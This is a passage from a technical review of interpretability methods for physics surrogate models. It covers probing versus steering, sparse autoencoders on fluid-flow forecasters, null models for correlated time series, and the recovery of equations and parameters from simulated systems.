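*Readable Is Not Steerable* is a preprint by a single author, Modgil, and nobody appears to have published a reply or a replication yet. An AI coding agent wrote and ran the code and drafted the pre-registrations for Modgil's approval, and AI tools helped draft the manuscript. No outside reviewer approved the plans before the tests. But the code, the plans and the deviations from them are public, and repeating the work would take little computing, since all of it took about 70 hours on one consumer graphics card.

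All the results come from one kind of small convolutional encoder and one simulator on a 64 × 64 grid. Enstrophy is also special in two dimensions, as explained earlier, and Modgil claims nothing about three-dimensional flow. Larger surrogates may be easier to steer, and Rosenfeld and Sonnewald cite work by Fear and colleagues that applies steering vectors to Walrus.

The blog post *A weekend trying to teleport objects in Yann LeCun's world model*, by orikabeli, describes a similar gap in another simulated system, a small JEPA trained on a two-dimensional task in which an arm pushes a block. Small networks could read the positions of both from the JEPA's representation with an $R^2$ of at least 0.984. Editing the representation could move the arm, but every edit that moved the block sideways moved the arm nearly as far. In the training data, the block moves only when the arm does, and the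 author thinks the JEPA therefore never learned to separate them. The author proposes testing this by placing the arm and block independently in the simulator, but has not done so. The evidence is informal and weaker than Modgil's, because the main measurements come from further readings of the edited representation, with the decoded images as a visual check.

Language models give a closer parallel to the spectral-shape result. Xun (2026), in *Lagged Coupling*, tested six sizes of a language model at eight points in training. A probe could read the target almost perfectly at every point, but in 43 of the 48 combinations of size and training point, the effect of pushing along the probe's direction was not clearly different from that of equally large pushes in random directions. This is also a single-author preprint, and it edits one layer at a time. The choice of layer can matter, since *Read-Best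 Is Not Steer-Best* (2026) found that the layer where a probe reads a concept best is not the layer where steering works best. Modgil steered only the encoder's final representation, so the older networks might have responded to a push at another layer.

*Behavior Is Not Representation* compared steering directions in a language model with the features a sparse autoencoder had found for the same concepts. The directions with the largest effects on behaviour were nearly at right angles to those features. If the features are a fair guide to how the model represents a concept, a direction can steer the output without being the one the model normally uses.

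## Searching for physical features with sparse autoencoders

Because a sparse autoencoder doesn't label its features, a researcher has to work out what each one responds to. Two studies have tried this on networks that forecast fluid flow. One found a coherent set of features with physical meanings, while the other found patterns that mostly did not persist as the flow developed.

### Training a Top-K autoencoder

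In the autoencoder described earlier, the penalty that keeps most features at zero also shrinks the activations that the autoencoder needs. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, replaced it with a fixed limit on the number of active features. With $z$ for the network's activation vector and $b$ for a learned offset, the encoder and decoder are

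$$h = \mathrm{TopK}\big(W_e(z - b)\big), \qquad \hat{z} = W_d\,h + b$$

The TopK function keeps the K largest entries and sets the rest to zero. If K is 2 and the encoder gives five features the scores 0.2, 1.5, −0.4, 0.9 and 0.6, then $h$ is (0, 1.5, 0, 0.9, 0). The decoder rebuilds the vector as 1.5 times the second feature's direction plus 0.9 times the fourth's, plus the offset. Training minimises the squared error $\|z - \hat{z}\|^2$.

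A feature outside the top K has no effect on the reconstruction, so training doesn't adjust it. If it never gets into the top K for any input, it stays useless, and researchers call it dead. Gao and colleagues found that up to 90% of features died when they took no countermeasures. They therefore added an auxiliary loss, which gives the dead features a job. It selects the dead features with the highest scores, $h_{\text{dead}}$, and trains them to rebuild the error $e = z - \hat{z}$ that the live features leave behind:

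$$\mathcal{L} = \|z - \hat{z}\|^2 + \beta\,\|e - W_d\,h_{\text{dead}}\|^2$$

Gao and colleagues also initialized the encoder as the transpose of the decoder, so that each feature initially responds to its own direction. With this initialization and the auxiliary loss, only 7% of the 16 million features in their largest autoencoder were dead. *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026), for example, still uses the auxiliary loss.

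### Known physics as a check on features

Researchers who study language models usually judge a feature by reading the passages that activate it most. In a simulated flow, researchers can compare a feature's activity with the vorticity at every point and check whether the feature behaves the same way in a second run with a different Reynolds number.

Autoencoders need some external check, because they can reconstruct activations well from the wrong features. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) showed this in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, using artificial activations that were each a sum of about 20 directions from a known set of 3,200. Three popular designs accounted for about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the directions, and one of them found only 3. A fourth design, Top-K, recovered 99.9%. When some directions were much rarer than others, as is typical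 of real networks, Top-K recovered only 43% and the other three recovered 7 to 9%, and nearly all the recovered directions were among the most common. An autoencoder trained on a flow may also be better at finding widespread patterns, such as smoothly moving fluid, than brief events, such as two vortices merging.

A flow simulation doesn't include a list of the directions in a network's activations, so it can't provide this kind of test. Comparing features with vorticity shows only whether they correspond to a quantity physicists have named, and a mismatch has several possible explanations, discussed earlier.

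### Walrus on a shear flow

In June 2026, Rosenfeld and Sonnewald tried the comparison on Walrus, the 1.3-billion-parameter surrogate mentioned earlier. Walrus divides a two-dimensional frame into 32 × 32 patches and passes them through 40 blocks, each with one layer that combines information across time and another that combines it across space. Following earlier work on a weather model, Rosenfeld and Sonnewald chose a single layer in the middle, the spatial layer of block 20, where each patch has 2,816 activations. Their Top-K autoencoder had 22,528 features, eight times the number of activations, and described each patch with 32 features (K = 32), about 0.14% of the total.

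The autoencoder was trained on 112 shear-flow runs. Walrus received six frames from the simulation at a time and predicted the next one, so its errors could not build up over a long forecast. Walrus had also been trained on shear flow. Even so, its forecasts consistently contained too little energy at wavenumbers of about 8 to 15 and too much in finer eddies, an error that was invisible to the eye.

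To find physically relevant features, they summed each feature's activity over all 1,024 patches, which gave one number per time step. They calculated the rank correlation between this series and the enstrophy of a reference run with a Reynolds number of 10⁴ and a Schmidt number of 0.2. A rank correlation is 1 if both series rank the time steps in the same order, whatever the sizes of the values. Feature 11253 had the highest correlation, 0.85. About 99% of the shuffled correlations fell below the 0.30 threshold mentioned earlier.

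If no feature tracked enstrophy and the shuffled series were a fair comparison, about 1% of the features, or 225, would pass by chance. About 10% passed according to the paper's text, but a figure caption gives 6% of "non-zero" features. Excluding features that never activate should raise the share, so it doesn't explain the lower figure. Either way, far more features passed than expected by chance. When Rosenfeld and Sonnewald used the rate of change of enstrophy instead, the best correlation was only 0.50, barely above a threshold of 0.48. This may be because the rate of change drifts less steadily than enstrophy itself.

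The maps of feature activity also cast doubt on whether the features represent enstrophy. Feature 11253 was active mainly inside the channels between the shear boundaries. Two of the top features in a ranking across all runs, 7090 and 8245, were active in the layers that appear yellow and blue in images of the dye. Rotation in an early shear flow occurs mostly at the boundaries between layers, so all three features were active largely where enstrophy was low. Plausibly, the layers break up as the fluid mixes, while viscosity reduces the enstrophy. The activity of a feature that responds to intact layers would then decline along with enstrophy, even if the feature did not represent it. Rosenfeld and Sonnewald compare the maps by eye. Correlating each feature's map with the enstrophy map in a single frame would avoid any effect of decline over time.

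The best evidence for consistent features came from comparing the reference run with a run at a Reynolds number of 5 × 10⁴. At time step 15, the ten features ranked highest across all runs were active in very similar places in both. The similarity had mostly disappeared at the later steps examined, up to step 80. The early match is weak evidence because the fluid at step 15 still has much of its initial layered structure, so a feature that responded to fluid moving in one direction would produce the same match.

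Once the layers have rolled up, the vortices are in different places in each run, so the maps need not look alike. A vortex feature should still follow the vortices. Rosenfeld and Sonnewald looked for this behavior but did not find it. They could not match features across whorls of similar shape, and a feature's pattern could change completely from one time step to the next.

A third run had the same Reynolds number as the reference run but a Schmidt number of 0.1. Even its own top features formed no coherent patterns. The Schmidt number does not affect the velocity, so the enstrophy of the two runs can differ only because of their initial states. A feature that represented enstrophy should therefore have formed coherent patterns in both. In the run at the higher Reynolds number, the reference run's top features gave more coherent maps than the run's own top features did. This suggests that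 correlation with enstrophy in one run is a poor way to choose features.

Rosenfeld and Sonnewald acknowledge that their ranking method or their choice of layer and autoencoder could have produced the instability. They suggest that researchers may need to start with simpler models and scale up.

### Two series that fall together

The shuffling threshold can be misleading when both series drift smoothly. In this small example, the first row is the enstrophy of a decaying flow and the second is the amount of a chemical left in a separate reaction.

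| Time step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enstrophy | 10.0 | 9.0 | 8.1 | 7.3 | 6.6 | 5.9 |
| Chemical left | 40 | 37 | 35 | 30 | 22 | 10 |

Both series fall at every step, so their rank correlation is 1, even though the enstrophy falls fastest at the start and the chemical falls fastest at the end. Of the 720 possible orders of six values, only the original gives a correlation of 1, so the probability of such a match in a shuffling test would be 1 in 720.

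That would be right if all 720 orders were equally likely, but neither process could produce most of them. Enstrophy in an unforced two-dimensional flow doesn't jump up and down between frames. If an unrelated series is as likely to fall steadily as to rise steadily, the true probability that it has a correlation of 1 with the enstrophy is 1 in 2. Shuffling destroys the relationship between neighbouring time steps, as *Assessing the Significance of Directed and Multivariate Measures of Linear Dependence* (2020) explains, so the test treats the steps as independent.

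Longer series make the problem worse. With 100 time steps, the shuffled correlations have a standard deviation of about 0.10, so nearly all of them lie between −0.3 and 0.3. Two series that fall steadily still have a correlation of 1.

Neuroscientists know this problem well, because recordings from brain cells also drift. In a satirical demonstration from 2021, described in The Transmitter, Guido Meijer found that the activity of 70% of neurons in the mouse brain correlated with cryptocurrency prices. Harris (2020), in *Nonsense correlations in neuroscience*, simulated ten slowly drifting neurons and an unrelated behaviour. A standard regression test gave a significant result in all 1,000 simulations.

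A separate problem is that 0.85 is the highest of 22,528 correlations, one per feature, and the highest of so many would be large even for pure noise. With 100 independent time steps and independent features, the maximum for noise would be about 0.4, above the threshold of 0.30. To judge the best feature fairly, a researcher should record the highest correlation across all features for each artificial series, then compare 0.85 with those maxima.

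### Stricter null models

A null model generates the results to expect if two series are unrelated. One stricter choice keeps each series in order but shifts one of them in time. *A Shift Test for Independence in Generic Time Series* (Harris, 2020) proposes a test that takes the middle stretch of one series and slides the other past it by up to N steps in either direction. A real relationship between simultaneous values should be strongest at the true alignment. With N = 19 there are 39 alignments, and the relationship is significant at the 5% level only if it is stronger at the true alignment than at all the others.

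In the example above, this test would correctly find nothing, because two series that always fall have a rank correlation of 1 at every shift. But the guarantee against false positives requires one of the series to be stationary, meaning that its statistical properties don't change over the run. Enstrophy in a decaying flow isn't stationary, and the activity of a feature probably isn't either. For example, if the layers roll up at about the same time in every run, any two quantities that peak at that moment could pass the test.

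A circular shift, which moves the values that fall off the end back to the beginning, is worse because it adds a sudden jump to a steady decline. In the six-step example, every circular shift gives a correlation of 0.14 or less, so the true alignment always stands out. In Harris's simulations of drifting neurons, circular shifts and attempts to remove the trend were among the methods that gave false positive rates of up to 100%.

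Comparing a feature with the enstrophy of other runs doesn't require stationary data. Let $a_s$ be the feature's activity in run $s$ and $Z_s$ the enstrophy in that run. The researcher compares

$$\sum_s \rho(a_s, Z_s) \quad\text{with}\quad \sum_s \rho(a_s, Z_{\pi(s)})$$

where $\rho$ is the rank correlation and $\pi$ assigns each run the enstrophy of a randomly chosen run. A feature that merely declines over time would match another run's enstrophy as well as its own. Harris recommends at least five recordings for this test, and *The Well* has 40 shear-flow runs for each combination of parameters. The swaps should stay within one combination, since otherwise the Reynolds number could affect both the feature and the enstrophy. If all the enstrophy curves have nearly the same shape, however, even a true enstrophy feature could fail.

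A simulator also allows a stronger test, because the experimenter can generate one of the series at random, as Harris's most reliable method requires. A researcher could stir a simulated fluid with a strength that varies randomly over time, then check whether a feature fits the actual stirring schedule better than other schedules drawn the same way. A better fit would show that the feature responds to the stirring or its effects, but not whether it tracks enstrophy or energy, because stirring can change both. *Striatal action-value neurons reconsidered* similarly argues that a permutation test on brain recordings can show that a neuron's activity varies with a quantity, but that finding out exactly what the activity represents is harder.

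### Vortices behind a cylinder

A year before the Walrus study, Hu and Liu (2025) reached a much more favourable conclusion in *Interpreting CFD Surrogates through Sparse Autoencoders* (CFD stands for computational fluid dynamics). Their surrogate was a MeshGraphNet, which represents the fluid as a graph whose nodes are points on an irregular mesh. Each node repeatedly exchanges information with its neighbours before the network predicts the next state.

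Hu and Liu trained it on CylinderFlow, a set of simulations of fluid moving past a cylinder whose size and position vary between runs. There are 1,000 training runs and 100 test runs, each with 600 steps. Vortices can break away from alternate sides of the cylinder at regular intervals, which is called vortex shedding. The autoencoder expanded each node's 128 activations to 1,024 features. It used ReLU and a penalty on activation size instead of the Top-K rule. They then ranked the features by their variance, their average activity or the entropy of their activity, which is high when a feature takes many different values.

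Hu and Liu's first criterion was temporal consistency. They selected the 50 highest-ranking features over a whole run and the 50 highest-ranking at each time step, then measured the overlap between the two sets. In the test case they show, the overlap rose and fell with the vortex shedding. They take this as a sign that lasting features alternate with temporary ones. But when a flow repeats itself, anything a fixed network calculates from it repeats at the same interval, so an untrained network's features would follow the shedding too.

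To see where the selected features were active, Hu and Liu added up their activity at each node and marked the most active nodes. The top 20 were on the cylinder's surface. The top 85 also included the inlet, the outlet and the walls, and the top 300 extended into the wake. Hu and Liu describe this sequence as the physical order of importance. However, the dataset labels each node as fluid, wall, inflow or outflow, and a MeshGraphNet ordinarily receives that label as input. Features that mark the boundaries may therefore reflect the labels rather than anything the network learned about flow. Hu and Liu also show three of the ten features with the highest average activity, and these three are active in different places.

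The third criterion, vortex alignment, provides the only numerical comparison with other methods. At each time step, Hu and Liu treated the 10% of nodes with the highest vorticity as correct, then measured each method's precision (the share of its selected nodes that were correct) and recall (the share of correct nodes that it selected).

| Method of choosing nodes | Precision | Recall | Overlap (Jaccard) |
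|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder features ranked by variance | 0.70 | 0.52 | 0.43 |
| Autoencoder features ranked by average activity | 0.70 | 0.52 | 0.43 |
| Autoencoder features ranked by entropy | 0.64 | 0.48 | 0.38 |
| Length of the activation vector | 0.64 | 0.48 | 0.38 |
| Principal components | 0.57 | 0.43 | 0.32 |
| Random nodes | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.05 |

The length of the activation vector, which can be computed without an autoencoder, provides nine-tenths of the best method's gain in precision over random choice (0.54 of 0.60). It ties with the autoencoder's ranking by entropy, although Hu and Liu say that this ranking beats every method that doesn't use an autoencoder and conclude that the autoencoder consistently beats the alternatives. The close result is unsurprising, since the autoencoder's score at each node is a sum over many features and so roughly measures total activity.

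Position could also account for much of the alignment. Fluid sticks to the surface of the cylinder and moves quickly a short distance away, which creates strong vorticity there even when no vortices are breaking off. A method that always selected nodes near the cylinder might therefore score well. Hu and Liu don't compare their features with distance from the cylinder. The score also combines many features, so it doesn't show that any single one represents a vortex.

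The two studies disagree partly because they applied different standards. Hu and Liu looked for features active in physically important regions of a cylinder flow whose structure recurs. Rosenfeld and Sonnewald wanted each feature to keep the same role across runs and at later times, in a flow that breaks up and mixes. By Hu and Liu's standard, the matching maps at step 15 might have counted as a success. The surrogates also differ. Hu and Liu's MeshGraphNet is a small network trained on one type of flow, while Rosenfeld and Sonnewald studied a large network trained on nineteen scenarios, so the MeshGraphNet's features may really be more stable. Hu and Liu didn't follow single features across runs, so their tests can't show this.

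Neither study changes a feature and measures the effect on the forecast. *Sparse Autoencoders as a Steering Basis for Phase Synchronization* (2026) examines steering in graph-based flow surrogates. It comes from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, where Hu and Liu also work.

### The untrained-network control

Neither study reports a control with an untrained network, though results from language models show why one matters. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained autoencoders on language models with random weights. They used another language model to describe each feature and tested how well the description predicted where the feature was active. In many settings, features from random networks scored about as well as features from trained ones, and the gap was smaller for larger models. However,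 only in the trained models did features become less tied to single words in deeper layers.

Other measures separate trained from random networks better. In *SAEBench* (2025), autoencoders did much better on a trained language model than on a random one in most tests that used known labels, but only slightly better in automated descriptions. Heap and colleagues cite work on chess in which autoencoders found considerably more meaningful structure in trained networks than in random ones. They suggest that language may be unusual because its concepts already occur sparsely in the input. It isn't obvious whether fluid flow is more like language or chess in this respect.

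An untrained surrogate could score highly on enstrophy, which Modgil's linear probe predicted fairly well from an untrained network. An untrained Walrus's activations would also change as the flow decayed, so some of its features might well reach a rank correlation of 0.85.

The control would not require training another surrogate. Heap and colleagues randomised a trained network's weights while keeping their average and spread in each layer. Rosenfeld and Sonnewald could do the same to Walrus, train a new autoencoder with the same settings and repeat the ranking. For the cylinder flow, the control would test whether features from a randomised MeshGraphNet have a lower precision than the 0.70 reported.

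Korznikov and colleagues propose a further control, which keeps the trained network but restricts what the autoencoder can learn. One version fixes the feature directions at random values, and another lets them move only slightly from where they started. On language models, restricted autoencoders scored close to fully trained ones on how well automated descriptions fitted their features (0.87 against 0.90) and on causal editing (0.73 against 0.72). If random directions also tracked enstrophy or picked out vortices, a trained autoencoder's success on those tests would not be evidence that it had found the directions the surrogate uses.

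## Recovering known variables and equations from reaction-diffusion and other systems

Probes and sparse autoencoders examine a network trained for another purpose. Equation-discovery methods instead train a network to compress its input to a few numbers, called latent variables, and to find an equation for how they change. On a simulated system, researchers can score the result against the simulator's own variables and equation if they allow for different ways of writing the same physics.

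### Sparse regression inside an autoencoder

SINDy (sparse identification of nonlinear dynamics) is a 2016 method for finding an equation when the variables are known. The researcher writes down a library of candidate terms, such as $z_1$, $z_1z_2$ and $\sin z_1$, and fits each variable's rate of change as a weighted sum of them. The fit sets most weights to zero, and the remaining terms form the equation. SINDy fails on raw video because pixel values rarely follow a short equation, even when the filmed object does.

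Champion, Lusch and colleagues (2019), in *Data-driven discovery of coordinates and governing equations*, joined SINDy to an autoencoder, so that a single training run finds both the variables and the equation. An encoder $\varphi$ turns each frame $x$ into latent variables $z = \varphi(x)$, and a decoder $\psi$ rebuilds the frame. With $\Theta(z)$ for the library and $\Xi$ for the weights, the loss is

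$$\mathcal{L} = \underbrace{\|x - \psi(z)\|^2}_{\text{frames}} + \lambda_1\underbrace{\|\dot{x} - \nabla\psi(z)\,\Theta(z)\Xi\|^2}_{\text{rates of the frames}} + \lambda_2\underbrace{\|\nabla\varphi(x)\,\dot{x} - \Theta(z)\Xi\|^2}_{\text{rates of the latents}} + \lambda_3\underbrace{\|\Xi\|_1}_{\text{sparsity}}$$

The frames term is the error in rebuilding the input. The latent-rates term penalises any difference between how fast the latent variables actually change, which the chain rule gives as $\nabla\varphi(x)\,\dot{x}$, and how fast the equation predicts they change. On its own, this term would reward a network for shrinking its latent variables towards zero, since their rates of change would shrink too. The frame-rates term prevents this by passing the equation's prediction through the decoder and comparing it with the rate of change of the data, which the network can't alter. The sparsity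 term is the sum of the absolute values of the equation's weights. Every 500 passes through the data, the procedure also permanently deletes any term in the equation whose weight is below 0.1. A final 1,000 passes refit the remaining weights without the sparsity penalty, which would otherwise leave them slightly too small.

### The spiral wave

One of the three test systems was a reaction-diffusion system, though not Gray-Scott. Its two fields obey

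$$\partial_t u = (1 - u^2 - v^2)\,u + \beta(u^2+v^2)\,v + d\,\Delta u$$

$$\partial_t v = -\beta(u^2+v^2)\,u + (1 - u^2 - v^2)\,v + d\,\Delta v$$

with $\beta = 1$ and $d = 0.1$. The factor $1 - u^2 - v^2$ drives $u^2+v^2$ towards 1, the terms with $\beta$ make $u$ and $v$ oscillate, and diffusion couples neighbouring points. From the initial state that Champion and colleagues chose, a spiral wave forms and turns about the centre of a square.

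The network received only $u$, on a 100 × 100 grid, and had two latent variables. The library contained polynomials up to cubic order and sines, with 12 candidate terms for each variable and 24 in all. The model that Champion and colleagues selected kept two of the 24 terms and described a nonlinear oscillation. On test data, it left unexplained 1.6% of the variance in the frames and in their rates of change, and 0.2% in the rates of change of the latent variables. When they simulated the two-variable equation on its own, it left 0.01% of the variance in the latent variables unexplained.

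Of ten networks trained from different random weights, nine ended with two terms, but three of these described a linear oscillation and six a nonlinear one, with similar errors. The tenth kept three terms.

A little algebra shows that the linear version is sufficient. In an ideal, steadily turning spiral of this kind, every point oscillates sinusoidally at one shared frequency $\Omega$, so each frame is a mixture of two fixed images $a$ and $b$:

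$$x(t) = a\cos\Omega t + b\sin\Omega t$$

The two coefficients, $z_1 = \cos\Omega t$ and $z_2 = \sin\Omega t$, obey $\dot z_1 = -\Omega z_2$ and $\dot z_2 = \Omega z_1$. Principal component analysis, a linear method with no neural network, could find these variables too, so the spiral is an easy test.

The nonlinear models fit as well because all the data come from one run. Once the spiral has formed, its frames lie on a single closed loop, and a suitable bending of the coordinates can match that loop to any other cycle with the same period, such as one swing of a pendulum. A second amplitude would separate the two explanations. A linear oscillator takes the same time however widely it swings, whereas a pendulum released from 90° takes 18% longer than one making small swings. The test data don't help, because they are the last tenth of the same run, when the spiral is probably repeating positions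 from the training data. (It is unclear how many turns the run contains. The stated duration and spacing would give about 200 frames, but Champion and colleagues report 10,000.)

Both kinds of model are laws for one solution of the reaction-diffusion equation, not the equation itself. They don't include the diffusion constant, and they would not predict what happens from a different initial state.

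### Different equations for the same motion

The linear oscillator also has more than one correct equation. With $\Omega = 1$ it is $\dot z_1 = -z_2$, $\dot z_2 = z_1$. In polar coordinates, where $r$ is the distance from the origin and $\theta$ the angle,

$$r\,\dot r = z_1\dot z_1 + z_2\dot z_2 = -z_1z_2 + z_2z_1 = 0, \qquad \dot\theta = \frac{z_1\dot z_2 - z_2\dot z_1}{r^2} = 1$$

so the same motion is $\dot r = 0$, $\dot\theta = 1$. This version has one term where the other has two, and a rule that prefers the fewest terms would choose it. A smooth encoder can't produce it, however, because $\theta$ has to jump from $2\pi$ back to 0 once per turn. Floryan (2021), in *Data-driven discovery of intrinsic dynamics*, gets round such jumps by covering the possible states with overlapping patches, each with its own coordinates.

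In general, if $z$ obeys $\dot z = f(z)$ and $z = h(w)$ for a smooth, invertible $h$, then $w$ obeys an equation of its own:

$$\dot w = [\nabla h(w)]^{-1} f(h(w))$$

Trenta, Massidda and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying ODEs from Unstructured Data with Causal Representation Learning*, use this relation to show that, contrary to a common reading, the 2019 method's loss doesn't guarantee, even with the sparsity term, that each latent variable corresponds to one true variable or that the equation has the true form. *Disentangling Dynamical Systems* (2026) formally defines a system's parameters as identifiable if any two versions of the system that produce the same trajectories must have the same parameters. Parameters that don't meet this definition may still be identifiable up to a stated equivalence, such as reordering or rescaling.

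The change of coordinates has to be invertible. *Discovering State Variables Hidden in Experimental Data* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2021) suggests that a pendulum's kinetic and potential energies could replace its angle and angular velocity. But a pendulum 20° to the left has the same energies as one moving at the same speed 20° to the right, so the energies don't determine the state.

A network can also find the right variables and still get an unhelpful equation. Trenta and colleagues test their method on a model of predators and prey:

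$$\dot z_1 = 0.66\,z_1 - 1.33\,z_1z_2, \qquad \dot z_2 = -z_2 + z_1z_2$$

Suppose an encoder returned the logarithms $y_1 = \log z_1$ and $y_2 = \log z_2$. It would have separated the two populations perfectly, but their equations would be

$$\dot y_1 = 0.66 - 1.33\,e^{y_2}, \qquad \dot y_2 = -1 + e^{y_1}$$

These equations have no more terms than the originals. But a polynomial library doesn't contain the exponentials and would need many terms to approximate them. How simple an equation looks therefore depends on the library.

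SPEED-AE, the method of Trenta and colleagues, first separates the variables with an existing technique that uses extra information, such as a record of interventions on the system. It then transforms each variable separately until the equation is as sparse as possible. For polynomial equations, and under some further assumptions, they prove that this recovers each variable up to a power and a scale, $z_i = a\,w^p$. In the predator-prey model, for example, setting $z_1 = w^2$ gives $\dot w = 0.33\,w - 0.665\,w z_2$, which has as many terms as before, so sparsity can't distinguish $w$ from $z_1$. The proof assumes polynomial transformations, but these trained poorly, so the final version uses small neural networks that the proof doesn't cover. Trenta and colleagues report that this version still came closest to the true equations on all three of their test systems.

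Hidden variables make equations harder to recover. *Structural functional identifiability and model discovery in differential equation models* (2026) proves that complete records of every variable determine the unknown functions in a system of ordinary differential equations, but that this guarantee is lost if even one variable is hidden. The spiral-wave network also had a hidden variable, since it received $u$ but never $v$.

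### Scoring a recovered equation

The Lorenz system, a chaotic set of three equations, was another of the 2019 test cases and shows what a fair comparison involves. The true equations are

$$\dot z_1 = 10(z_2 - z_1), \qquad \dot z_2 = z_1(28 - z_3) - z_2, \qquad \dot z_3 = z_1z_2 - \tfrac83 z_3$$

and the selected network gave

$$\dot z_1 = -10.0z_1 - 10.9z_2, \qquad \dot z_2 = -0.9z_2 + 9.6z_1z_3, \qquad \dot z_3 = -7.1 - 2.7z_3 - 3.1z_1z_2$$

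Compared term by term with the original equations, the recovered ones look wrong because they have an extra constant and lack the term $28z_1$. Champion and colleagues then rescaled the variables and shifted $z_3$, which removed the constant and restored the missing term with a coefficient of 27.7. The other linear terms had coefficients of size 10.0, 0.9 and 2.7, compared with true values of 10, 1 and 2.67. The products $z_1z_3$ and $z_1z_2$ had coefficients of size 5.5 instead of 1, but a further change of units would fix both. The agreement is meaningful because the transformation has only four adjustable numbers, while the equations have eight coefficients to match, counting the constant that should be zero.

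Researchers can also avoid the transformation by comparing quantities that stay the same under any smooth, invertible change of coordinates, such as the rates at which small disturbances around a steady state grow or shrink. These rates are the eigenvalues of the linearised equations. At the steady state with $z_1 = z_2 = 0$, they are 11.8, −2.7 and −22.8 for the true system and 11.8, −2.7 and −22.7 for the recovered one. This comparison tests the equations only near that state.

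Champion and colleagues preferred the model with the fewest terms and used accuracy to break ties. Of their ten Lorenz networks, two had seven terms, the correct number, and two others had ten terms and lower errors, so accuracy alone would have selected a different model. On their simulated pendulum, five of the ten networks found the true equation, $\ddot z = -\sin z$, and those five were also the most accurate. The library of candidate terms contained $\sin z$ but not, for instance, $\sin 2z$, so it favoured an angle measured in radians over the same angle in other units.

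In *Discovering Latent Response Laws in Forced Physical Systems*, Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026) present FLARE, a method for systems driven by an outside force. They count an equation as recovered if it matches the original after a transformation $s = Az + b$, where $A$ is an invertible matrix. In their tests, one to three physical variables generated 64 measurements. The equation for a forced pendulum matched directly, but those for a forced oscillator and a rotating rigid body matched only after a transformation. They allow only this kind of transformation to avoid unrestricted nonlinear changes of coordinates. This is sensible, since the spiral wave shows how much a flexible transformation can hide, but a network that described the oscillator in polar coordinates, as $\dot r = 0$, $\dot\theta = 1$, would fail.

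The search for an equation can also fail when the variables are given. In the tests of *AutoSINDy* (2026), PySR, a symbolic regression program, predicted rates of change excellently in 22.3% of cases, but its equations met that standard in only 6.6% when run forward as simulations. Standard SINDy needed 46 operations to approximate a system whose true equations have 15, because its library lacked one of the terms. Champion and colleagues needed almost noise-free data to estimate rates of change. *Bayesian autoencoders for data-driven discovery of coordinates, governing equations and fundamental constants* (2022) and *A Robust SINDy Autoencoder for Noisy Dynamical System Identification* (2026) both try to remove this limitation.

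### Counting the state variables

The number of variables needed to describe a system is the same in every set of coordinates, so it is a less ambiguous target than the variables themselves. Chen and colleagues tried to find this number from videos of nine systems, including pendulums, a lava lamp, flames and a reaction-diffusion system. The correct number is four for a rigid double pendulum (two angles and two angular velocities) and six for an elastic one.

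They trained a network to predict the next two frames from the previous two, since a single frame doesn't show speed. The network compressed each pair of frames to a list of numbers, much shorter than the image but still longer than necessary, and each list is a point in a high-dimensional space. The points lie on a surface whose dimension is the number of state variables, and the Levina-Bickel method estimates that dimension from distances between neighbours. Along a line, doubling the radius around a point doubles the number of neighbours, and on a two-dimensional surface it quadruples them. If $T_j$ is the distance to the $j$-th nearest neighbour, the estimate at one point is

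$$\hat m = \left[\frac{1}{k-2}\sum_{j=1}^{k-1}\log\frac{T_k}{T_j}\right]^{-1}$$

Chen and colleagues report accurate results for every system whose number of state variables they knew. But they rounded each estimate to the nearest even number, because positions and velocities come in pairs, so any estimate between 3 and 5 counted as a correct 4. The rule suits pendulums but has no justification for chemical patterns. A steadily turning spiral, for example, has one state variable, its phase, and a method that rounds to even numbers can never return 1. A 2024 follow-up, *Automated Discovery of Operable Dynamics from Videos*, rounds to the nearest whole number instead. The later method FLARE also estimates the dimension before it fits an equation.

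A method can find the right number of variables without finding familiar ones. Chen and colleagues trained a second autoencoder with the estimated number of latent variables, then used 30% of the labelled data to fit a small nonlinear network that predicts physical quantities from them. For the single pendulum, the errors were about 6° in angle and 43° per second in angular velocity, compared with 20° and 135° per second for two principal components of the larger representation. This test is lenient because any latent variables score well if the small network can convert them into the physical quantities. *Aligning AI-driven discovery with human intuition* (2024) sets a stricter goal by looking for variables that people can also interpret.

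### Recovering the constants of an equation

To find governing parameters, a method needs data from runs with different values. Lu, Kim and Soljačić (2019), in *Extracting Interpretable Physical Parameters from Spatiotemporal Systems using Unsupervised Learning*, trained a network whose encoder reads one part of a run and produces five latent numbers. The decoder receives the first frame of another part of the same run and has to predict what follows. The frame already gives the decoder the state, so the latent numbers are useful mainly for what the two parts share, which is the parameters. They determine the decoder's weights, much as a viscosity determines the coefficients of a solver. With $\hat y_t$ for the predicted frames, the loss is

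$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_t (y_t - \hat y_t)^2 + \beta\sum_i D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\mathcal{N}(\mu_i,\sigma_i^2)\,\|\,\mathcal{N}(0,1)\big)$$

For each latent number, the encoder outputs a normal distribution with mean $\mu_i$ and variance $\sigma_i^2$. The second term penalises any departure from the standard normal distribution, which is the same for every run, so a latent number that doesn't improve the forecasts reverts to noise. The network never receives the true parameters. The table shows how well a linear fit on the remaining latent numbers predicted them.

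| System | Parameters varied | Latent numbers in use | $R^2$, clean training data | $R^2$, 10% noise added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kuramoto-Sivashinsky (chaotic waves) | Damping | 1 | 0.993 | 0.995 |
| Nonlinear Schrödinger (light pulses) | Strength of nonlinearity | 1 | 0.997 | 0.998 |
| Convection-diffusion (drifting dye) | Diffusion constant | 3, shared | 0.963 | 0.959 |
| | Horizontal drift | | 0.997 | 0.994 |
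| | Vertical drift | | 0.998 | 0.996 |

The model used the correct number of latent variables each time, but that number depends on $\beta$, which Lu and colleagues tuned for each dataset. They note that a very high $\beta$ leaves no latent variables in use, while a very low one fails to keep them independent.

The drift velocity is another case of equivalent coordinates. One latent number had an $R^2$ of 0.205 with the horizontal drift and 0.818 with the vertical drift, roughly as expected for an axis tilted 63° from the horizontal. Nothing in the physics makes the horizontal direction special, so there was no reason for the network's axes to align with the simulator's. This would be a partial failure under a score that required one latent number per parameter, but a linear fit on both latent numbers recovers each drift component almost exactly.

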